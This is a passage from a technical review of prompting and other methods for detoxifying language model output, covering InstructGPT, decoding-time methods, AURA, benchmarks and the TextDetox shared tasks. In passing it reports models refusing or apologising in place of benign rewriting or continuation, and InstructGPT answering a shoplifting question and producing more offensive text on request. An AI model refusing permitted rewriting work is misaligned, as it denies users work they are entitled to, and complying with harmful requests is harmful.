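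Prompts that simply ask for good behaviour seem to work better on larger models. Leong and colleagues cite Ganguli and others (2023) as evidence that only models with more than about 22 billion parameters can avoid harmful output when guided by a positive prefix alone. GPT2-large, the model on which Feng and colleagues tested the style prompts, has less than a twentieth of that number, so on this evidence it was too small to benefit much from them.

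The contrast methods need more access to the model and more computation than a style prompt. For self-debiasing and contrastive conditioning, the operator must obtain the probabilities of all possible next tokens under several prompts and choose each token from the combined result. Toxification reversal changes the model's internal vectors, so it cannot be used on a model available only through an online service. Self-debiasing against six attributes needs seven runs of the model for every token, contrastive conditioning needs three, and toxification reversal needs two, the first of which processes two prompts together. A style prompt needs a single run and no access to token probabilities or internal vectors.

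## Tests on instruction-tuned models

Both style prompts had weak effects on GPT-2, a base model. Ouyang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether instruction tuning helps, because they gave the same request to GPT-3 and to its tuned version, InstructGPT. As in most tests on tuned models, they asked for a polite continuation of a text rather than a rewrite.

### The same request before and after training

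Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, drawn evenly from the whole range of toxicity, so the scores are higher than they would be on an ordinary sample. Each model continued the openings under three conditions: with no instruction, after a request to complete the sentence "in a polite, respectful, and unbiased manner", and after a request for "maximally biased and offensive language". The models always chose the most probable next token and stopped at the first line break. The table gives the average Perspective API score of the continuations.

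| Model | Parameters | No instruction | Respectful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 0.228 | 0.211 | 0.250 |
| GPT-3 | 6 billion | 0.229 | 0.232 | 0.261 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| InstructGPT | 1.3 billion | 0.228 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| InstructGPT | 6 billion | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.512 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Asking for respectful output made almost no difference to the two larger GPT-3 models, but it lowered InstructGPT's average toxicity score by 10% to 21%, depending on the model's size. Without an instruction, InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3, so its training had made it more responsive to requests for politeness but not more polite by default.

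The training also made InstructGPT more responsive to the opposite request. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for offensive language, the score of the largest InstructGPT rose by 71%, compared with 23% for the largest GPT-3, and the score of the middle-sized InstructGPT more than doubled. One reason for the larger effect is that an average of 0.23 has more room to rise than to fall. Another is that the training data put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues give this same reason for why InstructGPT answered a question about how to shoplift.

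The respectful request produced a modest improvement, about the same size as the 16% reduction that augmented style prompting achieved on GPT-2, although the openings and the scoring differed. The paper's main figure of about 25% fewer toxic outputs is larger than the 16% gap between the average scores of the two largest models. Both figures can be right if the first counts outputs above a toxicity threshold, because a small drop in the average can bring many borderline texts below it.

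Larger models did not consistently do better, and the smallest InstructGPT responded most to the respectful request. This seems to conflict with evidence cited by Leong and colleagues that a positive prefix works only on models with more than about 22 billion parameters. That threshold may apply to avoiding harm altogether, while a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the right training may still produce somewhat milder text.

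Ouyang and colleagues confirmed the main result with human raters, who judged how three models with 175 billion parameters continued 1,729 openings, with and without the request to be respectful. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 with the request and about equally toxic without it. The third model, trained only on demonstrations of good answers and not on rankings, was the least toxic. But its continuations fitted the openings worst and raters liked them least, possibly because many were very short or degenerate.

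Although the respectful request included the word "unbiased", it made the largest InstructGPT more biased by the measure Ouyang and colleagues used. Their separate bias test uses pairs of sentences that differ in the social group they mention. An unbiased model would assign both sentences the same probability, but InstructGPT favoured one sentence of each pair more strongly with the request than without it. Ouyang and colleagues could not tell whether the favoured sentences were the stereotypical ones.

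### Human ratings of one plain request

On GPT-2, methods that changed the model's internal calculations or its input did far better than asking the model to avoid toxic text. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) found the opposite ranking on instruction-tuned models. The study used each method to generate one continuation for each of 50 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Three crowd workers rated every continuation from 1 to 10, separately for non-toxicity and fluency.

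The zero-shot prompt simply gave the opening, followed by an instruction to continue the text and "Make the output nontoxic". Ashok and Póczos did not define toxicity or try other wordings. The few-shot prompt added two examples of the task. Ashok wrote the continuations for the human baseline himself, so they represent one competent writer and not the best that people can do.

The competing methods included FUDGE and NeuroLogic, which both change the next-token probabilities according to how the text is likely to turn out. FUDGE uses a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished one will be acceptable. NeuroLogic has the model generate a likely ending for each candidate token and scores the ending. To build the classifiers, a step the prompts did not need, Ashok and Póczos generated three continuations for each of up to 10,000 openings and had GPT-3.5 label them.

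The table shows non-toxicity ratings for three families of 7-billion-parameter models. "Greedy" means that the base model received no request and continued the opening with the most probable token at each step.

| Family | Base model, greedy | Best decoding-time method | Tuned model, zero-shot | Tuned model, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 6.48 | 7.48 | 7.86 | 7.72 |
| Falcon | 6.36 | 7.12 | 7.69 | 7.76 |
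| MPT | 6.24 | 7.40 | 7.83 | 7.70 |

The human baseline was 7.92, just above the zero-shot prompt on Mistral Instruct.

How many of these gaps are meaningful depends on a figure of ±0.43 that Ashok and Póczos attach to the ratings. They describe it as an average standard deviation, which is a measure of spread and not a margin of error, and they do not specify what it is the spread of. If it is the spread among the 50 continuations, the standard error of a difference between two methods is

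$$0.43 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{50}} \approx 0.09$$

On this reading, the zero-shot prompt's lead of 0.38 over the best decoding-time method on Mistral is more than four standard errors. The gaps between zero-shot and few-shot (0.14) and between the human and the zero-shot prompt (0.06) could easily be chance. But ratings on a ten-point scale usually spread more widely than 0.43, so the true uncertainty is probably larger and the lead of 0.38 less certain. The gap of 1.38 between zero-shot prompting and greedy output is credible on any reasonable reading.

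Both prompts beat every decoding-time method in all three model families, which adds some support. But for Falcon and MPT, Ashok and Póczos ran the prompts on the tuned model and the other methods on the base model, so the comparison also includes the effect of tuning. They ran both kinds of method on the same tuned model only for Mistral. They also chose the settings of the decoding-time methods from a few outputs on a sentiment task, and settings chosen for reducing toxicity might have done better.

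The tuned models might have been less toxic even without a request for non-toxic text, since Ashok and Póczos report greedy output only for the base models. The reranking baseline suggests that this effect was small. Mistral Instruct generated many continuations without such a request, and a classifier picked the least toxic one. This method scored 6.56, close to the untreated base model's 6.48, so most of the improvement to 7.86 seems to come from the request.

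Few-shot prompting had no consistent advantage over zero-shot prompting. It was slightly worse on Mistral and MPT and slightly better on Falcon, and the average difference over the three families was less than 0.1. This may be because the exemplars showed the model what a continuation looks like but not how to avoid an insult. One opening was about Kurdish troops and the other about genes. Neither was likely to lead to a toxic ending, and both continuations were ordinary factual statements. The exemplars in augmented style prompting have the same limitation.

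Fluency hardly differed between methods. The zero-shot prompt on Mistral Instruct scored 7.66, greedy output 7.49 and the human writer 7.54. But fluent text can still fail to make sense. In the same paper's sentiment test, which used an almost identical prompt, Mistral Instruct continued the opening "And ignorance of them contributes" with "to the overall quality of life", followed by praise for education and compassion. The tone is positive, as requested, but the completed sentence means that ignorance improves people's lives.

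### Eleven wordings on one model

Ashok and Póczos tried one wording on several models, while *Whispering Experts* tested eleven favourable instructions on a single model, Falcon-7B-instruct. The study drew 25 continuations for each of 5,000 openings and measured the share of openings with at least one continuation that an open classifier judged toxic.

Averaged over the eleven instructions, the share fell from 0.385 to 0.309, a reduction of about 20%. Nine instructions lowered it, and two, both of which listed harms to avoid, raised it slightly. The five instructions that mainly named things like toxicity, racism or harm averaged 0.349, while the six that mostly described the manner the researchers wanted, such as friendly, respectful or caring, averaged 0.275. This grouping is rough, since some instructions did both, but the difference matters for style prompting because "less toxic" names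 the harm.

The researchers used the instructions mainly to see how they combine with AURA, a method that dampens neurons inside the model. AURA treats each neuron in certain layers as a detector of toxic text. Using 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments, the researchers calculated how often a neuron responds more strongly to a toxic comment than to a harmless one. This quantity, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a neuron that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect detector. AURA multiplies the output of every neuron above 0.5 by

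$$\alpha = 1 - 2\,(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 keeps 40% of its output, and a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, keeps none. The method needs access to the model's weights but no further training, and it doesn't slow the model down.

| Instruction to Falcon-7B-instruct | Alone | With AURA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.175 |
| Be positive and always nice | 0.233 | 0.160 |
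| Write as a peaceful, ethical and wise person might | 0.261 | 0.131 |
| Continue in a more friendly and socially acceptable manner | 0.290 | 0.149 |
| Avoid harmful, racist, sexist, toxic or illegal content | 0.389 | 0.202 |
| Be polite and respectful, and do not exhibit toxicity or racism | 0.404 | 0.173 |

AURA alone reduced toxicity far more than any instruction alone. Adding an instruction to AURA lowered the share of toxic output by only about 5% on average, from 0.175 to 0.166. The wording of the instruction mattered more than whether one was included, since the best instruction lowered the share to 0.131 while three of the eleven raised it.

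This result seems less favourable to prompting than the ratings by Ashok and Póczos, who also tested Falcon's instruction-tuned model. The results differ partly because a rating of one continuation reflects the typical output, while a test with 25 draws measures the worst one. The wording also differed, and Ashok and Póczos did not test AURA, so the two studies do not conflict on whether prompting beats the alternatives.

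### Twenty clean continuations in a row

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions*, tested a wider range of models and varied the wording of the request. For their toxicity task, they took 203 openings from the challenging subset that score below 0.5 for toxicity, so the openings look fairly harmless but often lead to toxic text. They combined each opening with 20 differently worded requests for a non-toxic continuation. A model passes on an opening only if none of its 20 continuations scores above 0.5 on Perspective API. Continuations could run to 75 tokens rather than the usual 20, which gives toxic text more room to appear.

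The pass rule is strict, and it makes moderate differences in toxicity look very large. Suppose that each continuation has the same probability $p$ of being toxic. The model then passes with a probability of

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

The last column of the next table shows the value of $p$ calculated from each pass rate. The true average is higher when the risk is concentrated in certain openings, as it usually is, so these values are minimums.

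| Model | Kind | Passed, zero-shot (%) | Passed, few-shot (%) | Toxic continuations implied by zero-shot result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | tuned | 93.6 | not tested | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | tuned | 88.7 | 79.8 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | tuned | 83.7 | not tested | 0.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | tuned | 66.5 | 73.9 | 2.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | tuned | 20.2 | 41.9 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | base | 5.9 | 22.7 | 13.2 |

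The base models failed on more than 90% of the openings even though every prompt asked for non-toxic text. Most tuned models did better, but their results varied widely. Chen and colleagues attribute the good results to training on human preferences or similar alignment methods. Models trained only on examples of instructions and answers, such as Vicuna, did much worse. Size again explains little, because LLaMA2-7B-chat passed more often than the 13-billion-parameter version, which scored 56.7%.

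These figures do not show how much the request contributed, because Chen and colleagues did not run the models without it. Preference training often discourages abusive language, so LLaMA2-70B-chat might have passed the test on many of the openings even if the prompt had simply asked for a continuation. InstructGPT's training reduced toxicity only when the prompt asked for respectful text, but later models may differ.

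Chen and colleagues tested 13 tuned models with and without the five worked examples in the few-shot prompt. With the examples, nine improved and four got worse. GPT-3.5-turbo, the strongest of them, failed on 18 more of the 203 openings with the examples than without. All three base models improved. Chen and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the weak connection between the examples and the varied instructions that followed. If that is right, unrelated examples could harm a strong model, while a weak one would still benefit from seeing the format. However, the results for individual models are noisy, and two of the weaker tuned models also got worse.

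A model can also pass the test without writing a sensible continuation. One opening introduces what a man called Bynum allegedly wrote to somebody on Facebook. GPT-3.5 continued it with a courteous message about respectful dialogue, which is non-toxic but does not fit a news report of an allegation. Vicuna-7B apologised and promised to uphold its values. Alpaca-7B, another small tuned model, refused to engage in toxic behaviour and then began a new instruction about the benefits of yoga. Vicuna-13B wrote a message full of swearing, which was the most plausible continuation of the four.

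Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, also affects the results. When Chen and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.1 without changing the prompt, LLaMA2-13B-chat's pass rate rose from 56.7% to 70.4% and Vicuna-7B's from 21.7% to 37.4%. These gains are larger than those reported for many detoxification methods, so comparisons between prompts are only fair at the same temperature.

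### Asking the model to revise again

If one request helps a little, a user can ask again. In 2023, Ganguli and others studied models' ability to improve their answers this way, which they called moral self-correction. The user gives the model a general instruction, such as to make sure an answer doesn't rely on stereotypes, without pointing out what is wrong with the answer. The method was appealing because it requires no human feedback or second model.

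Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when the user repeats the request many times. They used Zephyr-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and ran ten rounds on openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The first request came with the opening. Each later request followed the whole conversation so far, so that with $q$ for the task, $i$ for the instruction and $y_0, y_1, \dots$ for the earlier answers, the model drew its next answer from

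$$P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, i, y_0, i, y_1, \dots, i, y_{t-1}, i)$$

From the second round on, the model receives a finished text and a request for a better version. The procedure is therefore closer to style prompting than the other tests on tuned models are, although the model wrote the text itself.

Toxicity fell over the first rounds and levelled off within about six on average. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, the same procedure reached its best result after one round, probably because these questions have only a few possible answers and no wording to revise.

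Liu and colleagues explain the settling in two steps. They suppose that an input activates either a moral concept or an immoral one inside the model, and that the answer depends on which is active:

$$p(y_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{c} p(y_t \mid c, x_t)\, p(c \mid x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the whole conversation up to round $t$, and $c$ is one of the two concepts. Repeated instructions increase the weight of the moral concept until it can hardly rise further. At that point the model's uncertainty about its answer falls, and the wording stops changing.

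As a hypothetical example, suppose an answer is toxic 2% of the time under the moral concept and 50% of the time under the immoral one. If the first request gives the moral concept a weight of 0.6, the answer is toxic 21% of the time. If the second raises the weight to 0.9, the rate falls to 7%, and at 0.97 it is 3%. Further requests cannot bring it below 2%, so toxicity can level off above zero. The limit depends on which answers the model treats as acceptable.

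To measure the active concept, Liu and colleagues trained a simple toxicity classifier and compared its direction for non-toxic text with the model's internal states. The states moved in that direction and stayed there, and the researchers call the concepts "irreversible" as long as the instructions stay positive. When they inserted an immoral instruction at the second, fifth and eighth rounds, the states immediately became much more toxic, which shows that earlier polite requests gave little protection.

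The evidence for the link between concept and certainty is weaker. Liu and colleagues picked two rounds of a conversation at random and trained a classifier to predict from the change in concept whether the model had become more certain. The classifier was right 83% of the time on 400 test conversations. But both quantities change steadily over the rounds, so a classifier could do well by detecting which round came later, even if neither quantity affected the other.

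Copying could also explain why the answers settle. Every earlier answer remains in the conversation, and a model that has just produced an inoffensive sentence can satisfy the next request by repeating it. Toxicity would then stop changing and the answers would become more uniform, as Liu and colleagues observed. Removing every answer but the latest from the conversation would help separate the two explanations.

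In practice, the finding suggests that a second or third request may be worthwhile but a tenth is not. Each round requires another full answer and lengthens the conversation. Over six rounds of revision, the model also has six chances to drop a detail, which is a greater concern when the text belongs to someone else.

### Recent methods and the missing test

Some recent research has returned to models without safety training. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) ran the experiments in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* on pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, and on GPT-2 Large, because such models are more likely to produce toxic text. Their method, TIDE, adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, instead of adding words to the prompt.

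TIDE first lets the model continue the opening and scores the result. It then adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates new continuations, and checks which changes lowered the toxicity. With $X$ for the embeddings, $\Phi(X)$ for the toxicity of the resulting text, $U_1, \dots, U_N$ for the random changes and $\mu$ for their size, the estimated direction of rising toxicity is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_j) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_j$$

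The method moves the embeddings a short distance in the opposite direction and repeats this, usually fewer than four times, until the score falls below 0.5. In effect, it searches for a prompt that nobody could type. A user who tries "less toxic", then "more polite", then "kinder" is also searching for a prompt that works, but in ordinary language and usually without a score as a guide.

The comparison with plain requests is incomplete. Saglam and Kalogerias list thirteen earlier detoxification methods and what each requires, but only self-debiasing uses a hand-written prompt, and the list does not include a plain request. *A Coin Flip Per Token*, also from 2026, does include one. TIDE also uses the toxicity score to decide when to stop, so a low final score on the same scale partly reflects its stopping rule.

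None of these studies tested augmented style prompting on an instruction-tuned model to reduce toxicity. Reif and colleagues ran the closest test of the prompt itself, on the dialogue version of LaMDA. The exemplars helped a great deal, but the test covered sentiment and unusual styles. For toxicity, the closest evidence comes from the few-shot prompts of Ashok and Póczos and of Chen and colleagues, and it gives little reason to expect a large benefit on a capable model. A direct test would have to compare the plain and augmented prompts on the same tuned model, with the same sampling settings, and check that the output is still a rewrite of the input.

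Such a test would also need harder material than these continuation tasks. The strongest models tested on them, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, are several generations old, and both already passed on about 94% of the 203 openings in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. That left only about a dozen openings where a better prompt could have helped.

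## Tests of rewriting against human references

Style prompting asks for a rewrite, but most of the tests so far scored continuations. Text detoxification, the task of making a toxic sentence neutral without changing its meaning, matches that request more closely. People have written neutral versions of the sentences used in this task, so researchers can compare a prompted model with human writers and with models trained for the task.

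The prompts in these studies are still worded differently from the style prompt. They typically contain instructions to replace everything offensive and keep the rest. The style prompt contains only a request for "less toxic" text, and the word "rewrite" implies that the meaning should be preserved.

### Pairs of toxic and neutral sentences

The standard English collection is ParaDetox, which Logacheva and colleagues released in 2022. It contains 12,610 toxic sentences from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw's comment data, each with a neutral paraphrase, and sets aside 671 of them for testing. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) explains that a crowd worker first rewrote each sentence politely, or skipped it if that was impossible. Other workers then judged whether the two versions meant the same thing and whether the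 new one was still offensive.

The test is easier than real moderation because annotators could skip sentences. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for later datasets built the same way. The Japanese annotator rewrote 600 of the 3,488 sentences considered and skipped most of the others because they were toxic throughout. For French, a language model first filtered out sentences it classified as having no neutral version, which removed about half of the highly toxic sentences but only 22% of the moderately toxic ones. The remaining sentences mostly combine swearing or an insult with a separate message, so a system that does well on them may still do badly on comments that are only abuse.

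### Three scores multiplied into one

The usual evaluation has three parts. A classifier decides whether the output $y$ is non-toxic (STA, for style transfer accuracy). A second model turns the input $x$ and the output into vectors and measures how close they are (SIM, for similarity). A third decides whether the output is grammatically acceptable (FL, for fluency). The joint score multiplies the three for each sentence and averages over all $n$ sentences:

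$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{STA}(y_i)\cdot\text{SIM}(x_i, y_i)\cdot\text{FL}(y_i)$$

The table applies this to "My neighbour is an idiot who never shuts the gate", with invented scores. The second-to-last column gives the plain average of the three parts for comparison.

| Output | STA | SIM | FL | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence unchanged | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
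| "idiot" replaced by "fool" | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| "My neighbour is an who never shuts the gate." | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| "What a lovely evening." | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| "My neighbour keeps forgetting to shut the gate." | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| "My neighbour never shuts the gate." | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Multiplying the component scores gives zero to a rewrite that changes too little and leaves an insult in place, and to one that deletes words and breaks the grammar. A rewrite that replaces the whole message with something pleasant scores close to zero. Averaging would give each of these failures a fairly high score, between 0.63 and 0.70.

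The product is biased towards the smallest edit that gets past the toxicity classifier. *GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) gives several rewrites of a threat to come to somebody's house and cut them. The version with "harm you" scored 0, and the one with "confront you" scored 0.95. A version that mentioned only "consequences" scored 0.69, and a polite request to leave the writer's edits alone scored 0.50. Many readers would find these last two less threatening than the "confront you" version, which still promises a visit to the house.

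The same bias affects the human references, which get a joint score of only 0.66 on the ParaDetox test set. The similarity score compares each rewrite with the toxic original, and human writers change more of the wording than a cautious system does. A joint score above 0.66 is therefore weak evidence that a system writes better than people.

### A bare request and worked examples

Pesaranghader and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 671 test sentences. Their zero-shot prompt was "Rephrase the following sentence by only replacing offensive, harmful, and swear words", followed by a reminder to use the remaining words. The few-shot prompts added between one and ten pairs from the ParaDetox training data. The researchers chose these pairs at random, by toxic words shared with the input, or by similarity in meaning to the input. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran two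 smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the same sentences.

| System | STA | SIM | FL | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| BART, fine-tuned on ParaDetox | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5, 5 random pairs | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5, 10 pairs with similar meaning | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
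| GPT-3.5, best output of all prompts | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5 pairs | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by Yu and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The bare request to GPT-3.5 slightly beat the fine-tuned BART model, an older and much smaller system. It also gave the cleanest and most fluent text of any single GPT-3.5 prompt. Its weakness was similarity, because the model tended to paraphrase the whole sentence at length even though the prompt told it to replace only the offensive words.

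Adding five random example pairs to the prompt corrected this, raising similarity from 0.74 to 0.85, but the share of non-toxic outputs fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The model evidently learned from the pairs to change less, and so sometimes left an insult in. Selecting the pairs carefully added only 0.02 to the joint score, much less than including pairs at all. On APPDIA, a second collection of about 2,000 Reddit comments with rewrites by sociolinguists, the request without examples scored 0.61, random pairs 0.69 and pairs with similar meaning 0.70. These gains are probably a little too high, since Pesaranghader and colleagues report results only for the number of pairs that worked best.

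The score of 0.89 comes from an ensemble of the zero-shot prompt and the fifteen few-shot prompts. For each sentence, the researchers kept the output with the highest joint score. A real service could do this too, because the three scores are computed without human references. But the 0.89 cannot show how good the rewrites are, because the same automatic judges both picked and graded them. When a judge overrates one of the sixteen outputs, that output is more likely to be kept, which inflates the score.

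The human ratings in the same study are more informative. Three annotators compared outputs from the prompt containing ten similar pairs with those from the fine-tuned BART model. They preferred the prompt's output in 76% of cases for non-toxicity, 81% for meaning and 84% for fluency. They did not rate the zero-shot prompt or the human references.

Llama 3.1 8B did far worse than GPT-3.5, largely because it often declined to rewrite. The prompt was also different. Yu and colleagues used a five-step instruction to have the models remove, among other things, "politically sensitive material" and impolite expressions, which may take much of the message out of a political comment. One of their five worked examples also loses most of its content, turning a specific accusation about whom the Catholic Church welcomes into "The church is full of unrighteous people". These choices may partly explain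 the low similarity scores, so the gap between the two studies can't be attributed to the models alone.

### A prompt that nobody can read

He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Prompt Once*, also describe their method as prompting, but their prompt contains no words. They use prefix tuning, which puts a sequence of trainable vectors in front of the input and leaves the model's own weights $\theta$ alone. With $\phi$ for the numbers that define the prefix, training looks for

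$$\max_{\phi}\; \log P(y \mid x; \theta, \phi)$$

over pairs of a toxic sentence $x$ and its neutral version $y$. They trained the prefix on 9,551 pairs from ParaDetox. Average toxicity on the held-out sentences fell from 0.775 to 0.213.

The result is weak evidence about style prompting, because nobody can type such a prefix, and finding one takes thousands of examples of the task, which a plain request is meant to make unnecessary. The method is closer to the artificial tokens that Wingate and colleagues trained, or to fine-tuning a very small part of a model. When Yu and colleagues trained such a prefix themselves, it made conservative edits, with a similarity of 0.89 but only 82% of outputs non-toxic. Its joint score was 0.63, lower than that of the bare request to GPT-3.5.

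### The shared task of 2024

In the TextDetox competition, teams detoxify the same sentences and the organisers score the results. The 2024 edition covered nine languages, with 600 test sentences in each. The organisers replaced the fluency classifier with ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences an output shares with the human reference. Crowd workers then rated 100 sentences per language for seventeen of the teams.

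The workers saw the original and the rewrite in random order and picked the more toxic one. A rewrite therefore got full marks for being milder than the original, even if it was still rather rude. This is the only score in these studies that measures exactly whether a rewrite is less toxic than the original. Separate questions covered meaning and fluency, and the organisers multiplied the results as before.

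| System | Method | English, automatic | English, human raters | Nine languages, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | | 0.711 | 0.885 | 0.851 |
| SomethingAwful | Llama 3, few-shot, modified model | 0.522 | 0.864 | 0.774 |
| SmurfCat | mT0, fine-tuned | 0.602 | 0.832 | 0.741 |
| erehulka | Llama 3, retrieved examples | 0.543 | 0.879 | 0.708 |
| mkrisnai | GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.475 | 0.890 | 0.681 |
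| Team cake | Kimi, few-shot | 0.408 | 0.907 | 0.654 |
| gleb.shnshn | Llama 3, zero-shot | 0.462 | 0.737 | 0.564 |
| Delete | removes listed words | 0.447 | 0.470 | 0.560 |
| mT5 baseline | fine-tuned | 0.418 | 0.677 | 0.541 |

Fine-tuned models got the highest automatic scores, while the raters preferred few-shot prompting in English. Team cake had a lower automatic score than simply deleting swear words, yet the raters gave it the best English score. ChrF probably caused much of this disagreement, because it gives lower scores to good rewrites that use different words from the reference. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthDetoxM* that it penalises any restructuring, however fluent, and tends to reward minimal edits.

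With 100 sentences, a score near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the best prompted systems and the human references are indistinguishable in English. The zero-shot system scored about 0.14 below erehulka, a gap of two to three standard errors, so the difference is probably real. But examples alone did not guarantee a good result. Another team gave Llama 3 a few-shot prompt and scored 0.741 in English, almost the same as the zero-shot system.

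In *RAG Meets Detox*, Řehulka and Šuppa (2024; team erehulka) built their system in steps, which separates the effect of examples from that of the other changes. An instruction with no examples scored 0.380 on the automatic measure across the nine languages. For each input, they then added the ten most similar toxic sentences from the organisers' data to the prompt, along with their neutral versions, and the score rose to 0.403. Restricting the examples to the language of the input, listing forbidden words, putting the closest example last and using a better search model raised it to 0.424. In English, the ten examples made almost no difference (0.525 before, 0.527 after), and more than a third of the average gain came from Amharic.

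This is a much smaller benefit than GPT-3.5 got from examples on ParaDetox. The scores and models differ, but the instruction may also matter. The later prompts in this series instructed Llama 3 not to rewrite the text "too much", and such an instruction can partly replace an example.

### The shared task of 2025

In 2025 the organisers added six languages and changed all three parts of the score. The similarity and fluency parts now used both the original text and the human reference, and the toxicity part used the classifier's probability instead of a yes-or-no decision. The organisers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on human ratings from earlier competitions and used it as a judge. They did not consider any of the language models they tried fit to judge fluency, because the correlation with human ratings stayed below 0.35.

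| System | Method | English, automatic | Nine languages, automatic | English, judge | Nine languages, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | | 0.822 | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.822 |
| ducanhhbtt | Gemma 3, fine-tuned | 0.734 | 0.685 | 0.871 | 0.798 |
| MetaDetox | DeepSeek, prompts only | 0.742 | 0.685 | 0.893 | 0.812 |
| mT0 baseline | fine-tuned | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.843 | 0.768 |
| HF_Detox | GPT-4o-mini, three examples | 0.726 | 0.636 | 0.888 | 0.768 |
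| GPT-4 baseline | zero-shot | 0.708 | 0.637 | 0.858 | 0.715 |
| o3-mini baseline | zero-shot | 0.688 | 0.562 | 0.893 | 0.676 |
| Delete | removes listed words | 0.473 | 0.536 | 0.453 | 0.558 |
| Duplicate | copies the input | 0.353 | 0.475 | 0.370 | 0.432 |

The organisers concluded from the automatic scores that "prompting alone appears insufficient", meaning a basic prompt without further technique. That conclusion is fair across the nine languages for which the mT0 baseline had training data, but less convincing for English. In English, the baseline led GPT-4 by only 0.019 on the automatic score. On the judge's score, GPT-4 was slightly ahead of the baseline, and a bare request to o3-mini tied for the best English result in the table. In the six languages without training data, GPT-4 was slightly ahead of mT0 on the automatic score as well, at 0.579 against 0.572.

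The revised automatic score also narrows the differences between systems. A system that copied its input averaged 0.475, compared with 0.126 under the 2024 score. GPT-4 therefore scored only 0.16 higher than a system that changed nothing.

*MetaDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, Saeidi Kelishami and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek without fine-tuning. Each prompt contained eight to sixteen worked examples and asked the model to name the toxic words, explain why they were toxic and then write mild, neutral and formal versions. The model produced fifteen candidates per sentence, and the team kept the best of each style according to similarity and toxicity. On 100 English sentences, this selection raised the score from 0.681 to 0.742. If this smaller sample is representative, the elaborate prompt without selection would have ranked below the zero-shot GPT-4 baseline.

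In the last step, the team submitted rewrites in all three styles to the competition's scoring system and, for each sentence, kept the one with the highest official score. That score depends on the human reference, which a moderator would not have for a new comment, so the result is hard to apply in practice.

Farid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, describe a simpler system that gave GPT-4o-mini a fixed instruction and three examples in the language of the input. Its English scores were close to MetaDetox's, which suggests that a short few-shot prompt already achieves most of what prompting can on these sentences.

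*Multilingual Text Detoxification*, the TextDetox organisers' GitHub page, lists materials for the 2024 and 2025 competitions and a 2026 benchmark for evaluation methods in nine languages. Testing the scores is a sensible next step because the rankings often changed with the scoring method.

### Task examples and unrelated examples

Every exemplar in these studies pairs a toxic sentence with a neutral one. None shows an unrelated kind of rewriting, so there is no direct comparison between few-shot prompting and augmented style prompting on detoxification.

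In Reif and colleagues' sentiment test, unrelated exemplars brought most of the gain that exemplars of the task did. That may not hold here. GPT-3.5's zero-shot outputs were already fluent and non-toxic, so it hardly needed exemplars to learn the format. Exemplars of the task helped by showing how small a good edit is. The seven exemplars in the augmented prompt show long, loose rewrites instead, and might well make GPT-3.5's main fault worse.

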